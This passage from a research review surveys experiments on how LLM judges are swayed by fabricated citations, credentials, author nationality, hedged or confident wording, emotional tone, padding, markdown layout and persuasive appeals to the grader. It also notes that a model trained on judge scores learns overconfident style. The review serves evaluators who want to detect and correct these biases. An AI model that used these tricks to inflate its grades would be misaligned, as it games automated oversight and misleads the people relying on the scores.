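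If people also rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, researchers could subtract their preference from the judges', as in the Chatbot Arena example. If the judges scored GPT-4.1 0.8 points above the human debaters and people scored it 0.5 points above, the judges' extra preference would be 0.3 points. To find its source, researchers could have people edit the transcripts into tidy prose without changing the arguments. If the gap then closed, the untidy transcripts would be the likely cause. If it remained, the judges might be responding to better arguments or to GPT-4.1's writing style, and telling these apart would require both sides to present the same arguments.

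## Do citations, credentials and famous names raise the grade?

An authority effect is a change in grade caused by citations, credentials or famous names. A real source can strengthen an argument, so most experiments use invented sources or irrelevant credentials, which should not raise the grade.

### Invented references

According to Ye and colleagues, an early test in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that fabricated citations could make LLM judges less accurate. Ye and colleagues also tested invented citations and stated identities in CALM, using 150 pairs of chatbot answers for each. The table shows how often six judges from 2024 changed their verdicts.

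| Judge | Nothing changed | Invented citation | Stated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.4% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 18.6% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5% | 13.5% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 17.4% |

The invented citation accounts for about 24 percentage points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's flip rate and 14 points of GPT-4o's, but only 1 point of GPT-4-Turbo's. With 150 pairs, a flip rate near 20% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so Claude's 5-point excess could be due to chance. Flip rates don't show whether the verdicts moved towards the cited answer. The judges' explanations suggest that at least some did, because they give citations as a reason for preferring an answer.

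Web addresses swayed the judges less than invented books and quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar. If so, a made-up link in a forum post may distort a grade less than a made-up book in an essay.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer judges, including two that reason at length before answering. When wrong answers carried statements of authority, the judges' average accuracy on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology fell by 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject. Averaged over the four subjects, GPT-4o lost 6.5 points, Llama 3.3 70B 14 and DeepSeek-V3 22. Of the two reasoning judges, DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 points and a version of Llama trained to reason like it lost 20, so reasoning went with a smaller loss for DeepSeek and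 a larger one for Llama.

On pairs of chatbot answers, the same cue changed average accuracy by −1 to +8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation sometimes makes the judge check an answer more carefully. A simpler explanation for the 8-point gain is an unusually low baseline. The judges averaged 66% on that dataset without the citation and 74% with it, but they averaged 73% in the bandwagon test's baseline, which also had no cue. On the multiple-choice questions, the losses are much larger than the differences between baselines.

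### AuthorityBench

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested the effect of citations on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts that cross true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It measures errors in models' answers about the claims, not the grades they give. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, marked the answers using the known truth of each claim.

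Fabricated citations raised all seven models' error rates on true claims, by 3 to 22 points. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate rose from 17.6% without a citation to 37.3% with a fabricated one, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32.1% to 47.1%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 12.5% to 22.7%. DeepSeek V3.2's rose only from 13.0% to 16.3%. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims for six of the seven models, with the largest increase, 15.6 points, for GPT-5.4-mini.

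When claims came with citations, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which suggests that a citation made them more suspicious of a claim whether or not it was true. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both. Neither pattern fits a model that simply believes anything with a citation, since citations would then reduce errors on true claims and increase them on false ones.

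Some of the suspicion may be justified. "According to Smith (2015), Paris is in France" is a claim about Smith as well as Paris, so a model can reasonably object if Smith never wrote it. Khurana and colleagues found that such openings were among the most harmful formats in most models, while a bare name and year did the least harm in six of seven. Many of the citations also came from the wrong field. DeepSeek V3.2 erred on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of those with a citation from another field. The study may therefore have counted some models as denying a fact when they were rejecting its attribution.

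Khurana and colleagues also state that pairing a true claim with a fabricated citation produced the highest error rate in every model, but their own figures contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of these prompts and on 42.2% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 16.3% and 19.4%.

The benchmark suggests that a citation can change whether a model accepts a premise, and so can change the model's grade for cogency. It doesn't show how large that change would be or whether the grade would rise. The models that became more suspicious might give a cited argument a lower grade.

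### Experts, beginners and famous authors

The prestige of the journal made almost no difference in AuthorityBench. Error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between four tiers of venue and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. But the comparison appears to pool true and false claims, so it could miss a real effect. If a famous journal made a model accept more claims of both kinds, it would make more errors on false claims and fewer errors on true ones, and the two changes could cancel out. The region suggested by the author's surname also made little difference.

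By contrast, *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that a person's rank had a clear effect. The researchers gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions, each followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." They varied the person's rank and whether the endorsed answer was right. The table shows how the line changed the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on medical questions, which was 54.3% without it.

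| Person endorsing the answer | Endorsed answer is right | Endorsed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The model followed the physician most, and it did worse when a first-year student gave it the right answer than when nobody did. It may have treated the student's low rank as a reason to choose something else. Other models followed the pattern less closely. Qwen2.5-14B became more accurate on algebra questions even when the person endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no safer than others, but the researchers took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave the answer letters, which seems to leave a reasoning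 model no chance to reason first. The conclusion may therefore not hold in normal use.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked LLM judges whether computer programs were correct, after adding comments attributing the code to an expert or a beginner. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs in four programming languages, the expert comment raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate by about 2 percentage points, and the beginner comment lowered it by about 6. Gemini 2.0 Flash barely responded to the expert comment, but its acceptance rate fell by between 3 and 4 points with the beginner comment. The comment "correct code" swayed GPT-4o more than either credential, by about 9 points. None of these shifts is justified, because comments don't affect whether a program works.

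Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, report a similar asymmetry for research. Weak author CVs lowered the scores of scientific abstracts more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. They paired each of 500 abstracts with one strong and one weak invented CV, and assigned 1,000 others to famous researchers in the same field. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, with and without the author information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the judges most affected by weak CVs, but strong ones did not significantly change its scores. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, was the least affected overall.

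However, the analysis could produce this pattern without any authority effect. Many abstracts had top marks from the start, so the detailed results cover only the lowest-scoring tenth for strong CVs and famous names, and the highest-scoring tenth for weak CVs. An abstract may be in the lowest tenth partly because the first prompt happened to give it an unusually low score, which almost any added text would then tend to raise. In the highest tenth, scores near the maximum have little room to rise but plenty to fall. Sajeva and Merialdo got identical scores when they ran each prompt twice, so random word choice doesn't explain the pattern, but the selection of extreme scores still could. Adding a neutral CV of the same length would show how much the scores move when the author is neither distinguished nor obscure.

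Other evidence does point to a prestige effect. Sajeva and Merialdo cite simulations in which GPT-4o mini was more likely to reject identical manuscripts when they came from less prestigious institutions. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tests whether LLM judges are similarly swayed by labels such as "expert" and "human". *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes institutional prestige as the most consistently documented identity-based advantage in human peer review, and *Need or Reputation?* (2026) reports that the size of this bias varies between fields and methods. An LLM judge trained to match reviewers' past decisions might therefore learn their preference for famous institutions along with their standards.

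### The author's nationality

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether an author's stated country changes how models rate a statement. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including giving no source and attributing the statement to "a person" or to a person from China, France or the United States.

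All four models agreed less when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese company's model, had the largest overall drop, 6.2% compared with no source. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4% and Grok 2's by 14.2%, but o3-mini's by only 2.6%.

The models' explanations suggest that they judged whether the statement suited its supposed author. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the assumption that this person would support the Chinese government's position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to an American. The direction of the effect also depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with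 statements attributed to a Chinese person and slightly less with those attributed to an American.

Germani and Spitale measured agreement rather than argument quality, and a rubric for cogency might give a model less reason to consider the author's likely views. But if a judge graded an argument by how likely its author was to make it, it would mark down anyone who argues against their own government. For example, it would give an argument for Taiwan's independence a lower grade when the author is Chinese, even though the reasons are just as strong.

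### When is deference reasonable?

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* classifies the authority effect as a response to superficial quality, alongside length and attractive formatting. This is fair for an invented book about decimals, but less fair for real sources and experts, because their statements are often true.

The physician in the medical test shows why. If p is the share of the physician's endorsements that are right, the line changes the model's accuracy by

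p × 38.1 − (1 − p) × 35.6 percentage points

This is positive whenever p is above 0.48. A physician who is right 80% of the time would raise the model's accuracy by about 23 points, so following the physician helps overall, even though it lowers accuracy sharply when the physician is wrong. But mentioning the first-year student lowers accuracy whether the student is right or wrong.

The value of an unchecked citation similarly depends on how often people attach citations to false claims. Suppose that 60% of premises in a set of essays are true, and that authors supply a plausible reference for half of the true premises but only a tenth of the false ones. The probability that a premise with a reference is true is then

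(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.88

If a chatbot makes it as easy to supply a plausible reference for a false premise as for a true one, the probability falls back to 0.6 and the reference is no evidence that the premise is true. A judge trained mainly on older texts, from when inventing a convincing reference took more effort, could therefore give references too much credit today.

An author's authority can support only claims that depend on what the author knows. If a nurse writes that hospital patients often avoid tap water, her experience is a reason to accept that premise, but not to accept that a ban on bottled water follows from it. A credential should have even less effect on a score for grammar, one of the criteria Sajeva and Merialdo used. Evaluators can therefore remove credentials before asking about the logic and restore them only if a premise depends on the author's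 testimony.

### Credit, ignore or verify?

An LLM judge without search may recognise a famous paper, but that is not enough to confirm what the paper found. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) found that models without external sources struggled to recover the citations in court opinions and often supplied plausible wrong ones. Recovering a citation is harder than recognising one, but the result suggests that LLM judges may be unreliable when verifying references from memory.

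Suppose three students submit the same essay defending bottled water, which relies on the premise that bottled water has a better safety record than tap water. Ana cites a real public health report that supports the premise. Ben cites a journal article that does not exist. Cara cites a real report about the price of bottled water. If the essay deserves 7 out of 10 for cogency with a supporting source and 5 without one, the fair grades are 7 for Ana and 5 for both Ben and Cara.

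| Policy | Ana (real) | Ben (fake) | Cara (irrelevant) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit every citation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Ignore every citation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Verify every citation | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Ignoring citations is more accurate than crediting them here because only one of the three is good. In general, if r is the share of citations that support their claims, the average error is 2 × (1 − r) from crediting them all and 2r from ignoring them all. Crediting is therefore more accurate when most citations are good, as they may be in a reputable journal. But it rewards Ben for inventing a source, and r will fall if other students copy him.

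Verification is only as good as the check. If the judge rejects a share m of good citations and accepts a share a of bad ones, its average error is

2 × [r × m + (1 − r) × a]

Suppose 80% of citations are good (r = 0.8). Crediting every citation then gives an average error of 0.4. A judge that searches carefully, wrongly rejecting 10% of good citations and accepting 10% of bad ones, has an average error of 0.2. A judge that checks from memory, rejecting 40% of good citations and accepting 50% of bad ones, has an average error of 0.84, so crediting every citation would be fairer than relying on its guesses.

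If the judge cannot search, the evaluator can ask for two grades, one assuming the source supports the premise and one assuming it doesn't. Ana, Ben and Cara would all receive "7 if the source holds, 5 if not". A person then has to check only the citations that could change a decision. The judge may still spot Cara's mistake by itself, because the title of her report shows it is about prices.

### Judges that can look up sources

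A search tool should help, but after finding a source, the judge still has to check that it supports the premise and that the premise matters to the conclusion. A careless judge might search for Cara's report, confirm that it exists, and check nothing else.

None of the experiments above tested a judge that could look up the references it was grading. Khurana and colleagues name a judge with access to a live citation database as a priority for future work. Evidence from legal research suggests that such a judge could choose a wrong source when the right one is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to choose the authority a court had relied on from a list that left it out. Most generative LLMs chose one anyway, some in more than four out of five cases. The most cautious specialised decision model did so in fewer than one in three.

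A judge searching for Ben's invented article could also settle on a real one with a similar title. The evaluator should therefore allow "not found" as an answer and ask the judge to quote the passage that supports the premise. A person should check any citation marked "not found" before the evaluator treats it as fabricated, since a real book may be missing from the database.

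## Do tone, hedging, length and layout change the grade?

A writer can change an argument's style without changing its premises, its sources or the author's name. Whether the grade should change depends on the rubric, as it does for other cues.

### Hedged and confident wording

An argument might read, "Discarded bottles pollute the land, so a ban would reduce litter." A hedged version is "Discarded bottles seem to pollute the land, so a ban might reduce litter." A confident version is "Discarded bottles undeniably pollute the land, so a ban will certainly reduce litter."

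*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this kind of change on 2,000 short factual answers. GPT-4o added common expressions of confidence or doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", and people checked and corrected the results. Five judges then marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted the answers GPT-4 wrote.

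| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, confident | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

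Four of the five judges became stricter with hedged answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, while GPT-4-Turbo became slightly more lenient. The size of the effect also varied with the text. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 points for GPT-4's right answers but by only 6.6 points for another chatbot's.

Hedging can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added expressions of doubt only to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

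People did not show this bias in the same study. Nine people marked 100 answers in plain, confident and hedged versions, with three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain and the confident answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. But they had the reference answers and only had to check whether each answer matched, so the result doesn't show how people would grade a hedged essay.

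Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found a similar bias in newer models and much longer texts. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each. They told it to change the wording but not the claims or evidence. Six LLM reviewers rated each version separately from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance.

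| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

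All six reviewers favoured the confident versions by more than chance would explain. Many of Gemini's changed decisions are probably noise, because its ratings of the same unaltered paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly every paper well above 4.5, so a lower rating rarely led to rejection.

Follow-up tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that LLM reviewers mainly penalize hedging, although the researchers conclude that the reviewers reward confident rhetoric. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions reliably above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings of all three reviewers tested (GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini). Removing words such as "clearly" had a smaller effect, and only Claude's ratings fell reliably.

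The hedged versions were also further from normal scientific prose than the confident ones. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. An author who is only a little more cautious than usual would probably be marked down less.

Some of the lower ratings may be deserved, because it is hard to hedge a claim without changing it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage from their own paper, which describes a way of altering a paper "while preserving" its content. In the hedged version, this becomes "while seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably give the hedged version less credit, because it no longer claims that the content is preserved.

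Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest relative preference for confident versions, choosing them seven times as often as hedged ones. Although it was easily swayed by tone, it also agreed best with the human reviewers on the original papers (0.882, compared with 0.835 among the reviewers themselves).

Newer judges seem harder to sway when a question has a known answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 questions about common misconceptions, with the wrong answers worded assertively and the right ones hesitantly. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The paper doesn't report accuracy without the altered wording, so we cannot tell how many of the remaining errors it caused. Judges have little need to rely on the writer's confidence when they can use a known answer, but they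 don't have one when grading a new research paper or an argument about policy.

### The cost to calibrated writers

Writers are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When they say "probably", they should be right more often than not, but less often than when they say "certainly". A judge that marks down hedging gives calibrated writers lower grades than overconfident writers who know just as much.

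Suppose Dana and Eli give the same 100 answers. They are sure of 60, of which 57 are right, and unsure of the other 40, of which 24 are right. Dana hedges the 40 she is unsure of, and Eli states everything plainly. If GPT-4o accepts answers at the rates in the first table, the expected number it accepts is

Eli: 81 × 0.927 + 19 × 0.179 = 78.5

Dana: 57 × 0.927 + 3 × 0.179 + 24 × 0.737 + 16 × 0.114 = 72.9

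Dana loses 5.6 marks for telling the reader which answers to check. A model trained on the judge's scores will learn to write like Eli.

How a hedge should affect the cogency grade depends on where it appears. A hedge in the conclusion makes the argument easier to support, because the premises can be weaker if they only need to show that a ban might reduce litter, not that it certainly will. A hedge in a premise weakens the support, but it should not lower the grade if the evidence for the premise is uncertain. The confident version of the bottle sentence should arguably get the lowest grade of the three, since nothing in it justifies "certainly".

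### Emotional tone

An angry version of "A ban would leave people without safe water in an emergency" is "It is outrageous that anyone would ban bottled water and leave people without safe water in an emergency!" Both versions give the same reason against banning bottled water.

In CALM's sentiment test, an LLM rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often six judges from 2024 changed their verdicts after these rewrites, when nothing was changed, and when the worse answer was padded.

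| Judge | Nothing changed | Emotional tone | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2% | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0% | 34.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 30.1% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4 | 3.0% | 32.1% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1% | 34.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.6% | 34.9% | 11.6% |

These judges mostly penalized emotional answers. Their accuracy usually fell when the better answer was made more emotional and rose when the worse one was. Ye and colleagues found that a cheerful tone had the least effect and a fearful tone the most, with anger and sadness in between.

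The effect is large, but emotion is out of place in a mathematics answer. One example in CALM states that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and then complains that reality is cruel, which arguably makes it less helpful, like the angry answer described earlier. Yin and colleagues also ran a sentiment test on science questions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 86.4% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 86.2% and Gemma 4 78.9%. They again gave no baseline.

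Emotion mattered less in the one test here that used actual arguments. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. Both people and LLMs mostly found the rewritten arguments as convincing as the originals. When emotion did make a difference, it helped more often than it hurt, particularly in political debates. This is nearly the opposite of the CALM result, probably because readers expect some emotion in a political speech and because the study asked about convincingness.

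Fear, anger and sadness can lower the scores of factual answers, but there is no good evidence here that they do so for arguments. The evidence on rudeness, sarcasm and politeness is thin, because CALM's four tones do not include them and the test on arguments varied the intensity of emotion instead. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varies the politeness of the prompt rather than the tone of the argument.

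### Appeals aimed at the grader

Some writers try to persuade the person grading them. Suppose a student calculates that 40 minutes a day for 5 days comes to 205 minutes, then praises the grader's expertise. The praise should not raise the score, because the answer is still wrong.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven such appeals on wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics collections. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the appeals. The table averages the percentage changes over the six collections for the four judges with the most detailed results.

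| Appeal | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge approved similar work before | +4.9% | +2.4% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| The author's effort deserves a fair return | +2.6% | +2.1% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| The solution fits the judge's own values | +4.6% | +1.5% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| An expert has checked the solution | +4.6% | +1.4% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | +0.5% | +1.1% | +0.9% | −1.1% |
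| Most people agree with the solution | +0.6% | +1.4% | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Pity for the author | −1.2% | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, and at least some appeals did raise each judge's scores. But they calculate the strength of each appeal only from the cases where the score rose. By that method, claiming that most people agree raises scores by 1.41%. When the cases where it lowered scores are included, scores fell by 0.7% on average. Across all seven appeals, GPT-4o's scores fell slightly on average.

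The effects were also small. The largest rise in the results behind the table was 8.0%, from 3.88 to 4.19 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one collection. The more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions about 4 out of 5 even without persuasion. Some partial credit may be fair, but the judge seems to have missed many of the errors.

Combining two appeals raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by up to 10.6% on one collection, compared with 3.4% for the most effective single appeal. When the same model compared pairs of solutions, adding an appeal to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to at most 42%. Some of those extra wins came from pairs that had been ties.

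The appeals were less effective on the reasoning model o4-mini, which gave the wrong solutions only 1.57 and 1.37 points on the two collections tested. They raised its scores by 1.4% to 4.6% on the first collection, which had only 40 problems. On the second, six of the seven appeals lowered its scores, by 4.0% to 17.9%. Hwang and colleagues consider the lower scores desirable because a judge should be suspicious of attempts to manipulate it. That is reasonable for a plea to the grader, but a judge that also penalised ordinary emotional appeals to readers would be bad at grading how effective an argument is.

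### Added words and added content

Longer arguments often deserve higher grades because they contain more reasons, so a test of length has to separate the two. Compare three versions of a sentence:

- Original: "Plastic bottles pollute the land, so shops should stop selling them."
- Added words: "Plastic bottles cause pollution, and the land is one of the things this pollution affects, so it follows that shops should stop selling plastic bottles."
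- Added content: "Plastic bottles pollute the land because most people throw them away after one use, so shops should stop selling them."

The third version gives a reason to believe the premise, while the second only takes longer to read.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. The bias score is

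b = share of pairs where the longer answer wins − share where the shorter answer wins

so it is 0 for a judge with no preference and 1 for one that always prefers the longer answer. The table also shows the result of a similar test for layout, where b is positive if the judge prefers the formatted answer.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
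| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models clearly tended to pick the padded answers. Claude picked the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. The padded answers, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, also contained some elaboration that a reader might find helpful even without new facts.

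In a second test, Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, which removed real content. All five judges preferred the full answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. Soumik takes this as evidence that the judges respond to more than length. For Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour padding, the result suggests that they recognise missing content. It doesn't show this for Gemini or Llama, because a judge that always picked the longer text would prefer the full answer in every pair.

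LLM judges usually still choose the better answer when the worse one is padded to make it longer. In the CALM test, padding changed between 2.3% and 11.6% of verdicts. When Yin and colleagues tested longer wrong answers to mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b chose the right answer 94% and 95% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 76.4% of the time. Ye and colleagues also note that some judges penalize very long answers, so padding may not always help.

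A 2026 study by Kousha and Thelwall, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found that in many fields ChatGPT's evaluations of research papers were more strongly associated with length and complex language than experts' evaluations were. This is a correlation across different papers, and the longer ones may also have had more content. Some benchmarks statistically adjust their results for length, but the adjustment has to avoid removing credit for added content.

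### Headings, lists and equations

Layout can change without adding any words to the reasoning. For example, "Bottles pollute the land and most contain only filtered tap water, so shops should stop selling them" can become:

> **Reasons**
> - Bottles pollute the land.
> - Most contain only filtered tap water.
>
> **Conclusion:** Shops should stop selling them.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, the 2024 study that tested fabricated citations, also reported a "beauty bias". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* describes this as judges' tendency to favour visually appealing content, whether or not it is valid.

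Soumik's more recent results for layout, in the table above, come from pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders, to rule out a position effect. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. One of these four, Claude Sonnet 4, showed no preference for padding, so a judge can be unaffected by length and still be swayed by layout.

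Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between the people and the most biased judges is too large for readability to explain easily.

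Yin and colleagues tested whether formatting can make judges prefer a wrong answer. They added typeset equations, step headings and labels to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and left the correct solutions in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 91.2%. Soumik used different judges and texts, but together the two studies' results fit Ye and colleagues' suggestion that cues matter most when two answers are close in quality. If so, layout could decide between two good essays. However, neither Yin and colleagues nor Soumik tested essays, and Soumik did not test headings, lists and bold text separately.

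### When is style part of a good argument?

One objection to these tests is that clear structure and a civil tone are part of arguing well. Under the definitions from Wachsmuth and colleagues, that objection holds for only some qualities.

| Change | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges that match the evidence | Same or higher, since the conclusion claims no more than the premises support | Depends on the audience | Higher if they acknowledge a real objection |
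| Anger | Same | Higher or lower, depending on the audience | Lower if it makes the issue harder to resolve |
| Flattering the grader | Same | Same | Same |
| Added words | Same | Lower if they bore or confuse readers | Same |
| An added reason | Higher if it is acceptable and relevant | Usually higher | Higher if it answers an objection |
| Headings and lists | Same | Higher if they help readers | Same |

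A teacher who wants to reward clear writing can give it a separate score. A better layout should then raise the clarity score but not the cogency score, unless the text was so badly organised that the judge could not work out which premises supported which conclusion.

LLM reviewers can sometimes judge a paper's research separately from its writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the papers in grammatical styles typical of native and non-native English writers. The reviews praised the presentation of the native-style versions more often and criticised it less often, but none of the six reviewers reliably gave them higher overall ratings. The confident versions also received more praise for presentation, but their reviews were more positive about methodology, theory and contribution too.

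Naming the criteria may not be enough to prevent this. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content, then padded one summary or made it more assertive. With a simple prompt, either change moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary. When the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria, padding moved 9% to 14% and assertiveness 8% to 14%. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give too much credit to an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency. They report no confidence intervals, so the difference between the prompts is uncertain, but the judges clearly did not penalise padding for making a summary less concise.

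## What happens when karma, votes or earlier scores are in the pasted text?

An evaluator who pastes a forum post into a chatbot often pastes other readers' opinions of it too. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, each comment has a line above its text showing the author's name in bold, the comment's karma and a separate score for how far readers agree with it. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* criticises this order because readers see what others think before forming their own opinion. Icons beside the text show reactions to particular lines, and replies appear underneath.

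Copying the page, printing it to a PDF or downloading it with a script can carry all of this into the prompt. The votes may then appear as two unlabelled numbers, such as 41 and −6. If the judge treats the agreement score as a measure of quality, it may mark down a well-argued comment because its conclusion is unpopular. Replies can also affect the grade. A reply that points out a real flaw may help the judge find it, but one that says only "Upvoted" gives an opinion without a reason.

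A quarrel on LessWrong illustrates how votes can end up in the pasted text. A user whose post had been voted down published a ChatGPT assessment that criticised an opponent. The opponent replied with an assessment from Claude 3.7 that took the other side, and said Claude could not have known who was asking. But the opponent had given Claude forum pages printed to PDF, which would probably have kept the names and vote counts. We can't tell from the exchange whether the votes affected either verdict.

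Some of the experiments below told the judge what most people prefer, and others showed it an earlier score. None gave a judge a karma score, so they can only suggest how karma would affect one.

### Telling the judge what most people prefer

Tests of the bandwagon effect claim that a majority exists without giving its reasons, unlike the test with three reviewers in *Jagged Judges*.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a bandwagon test in its benchmark, CoBBLEr. The judge reads answers from "System Star" and "System Square" and picks the more coherent one, after the prompt tells it that 85% of people believe one of the systems is better. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which ran the benchmark on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes 50 questions with answers from 16 models, compared in every possible pairing.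 The prompt forbids any explanation, so the judge cannot write down why the majority might be wrong.

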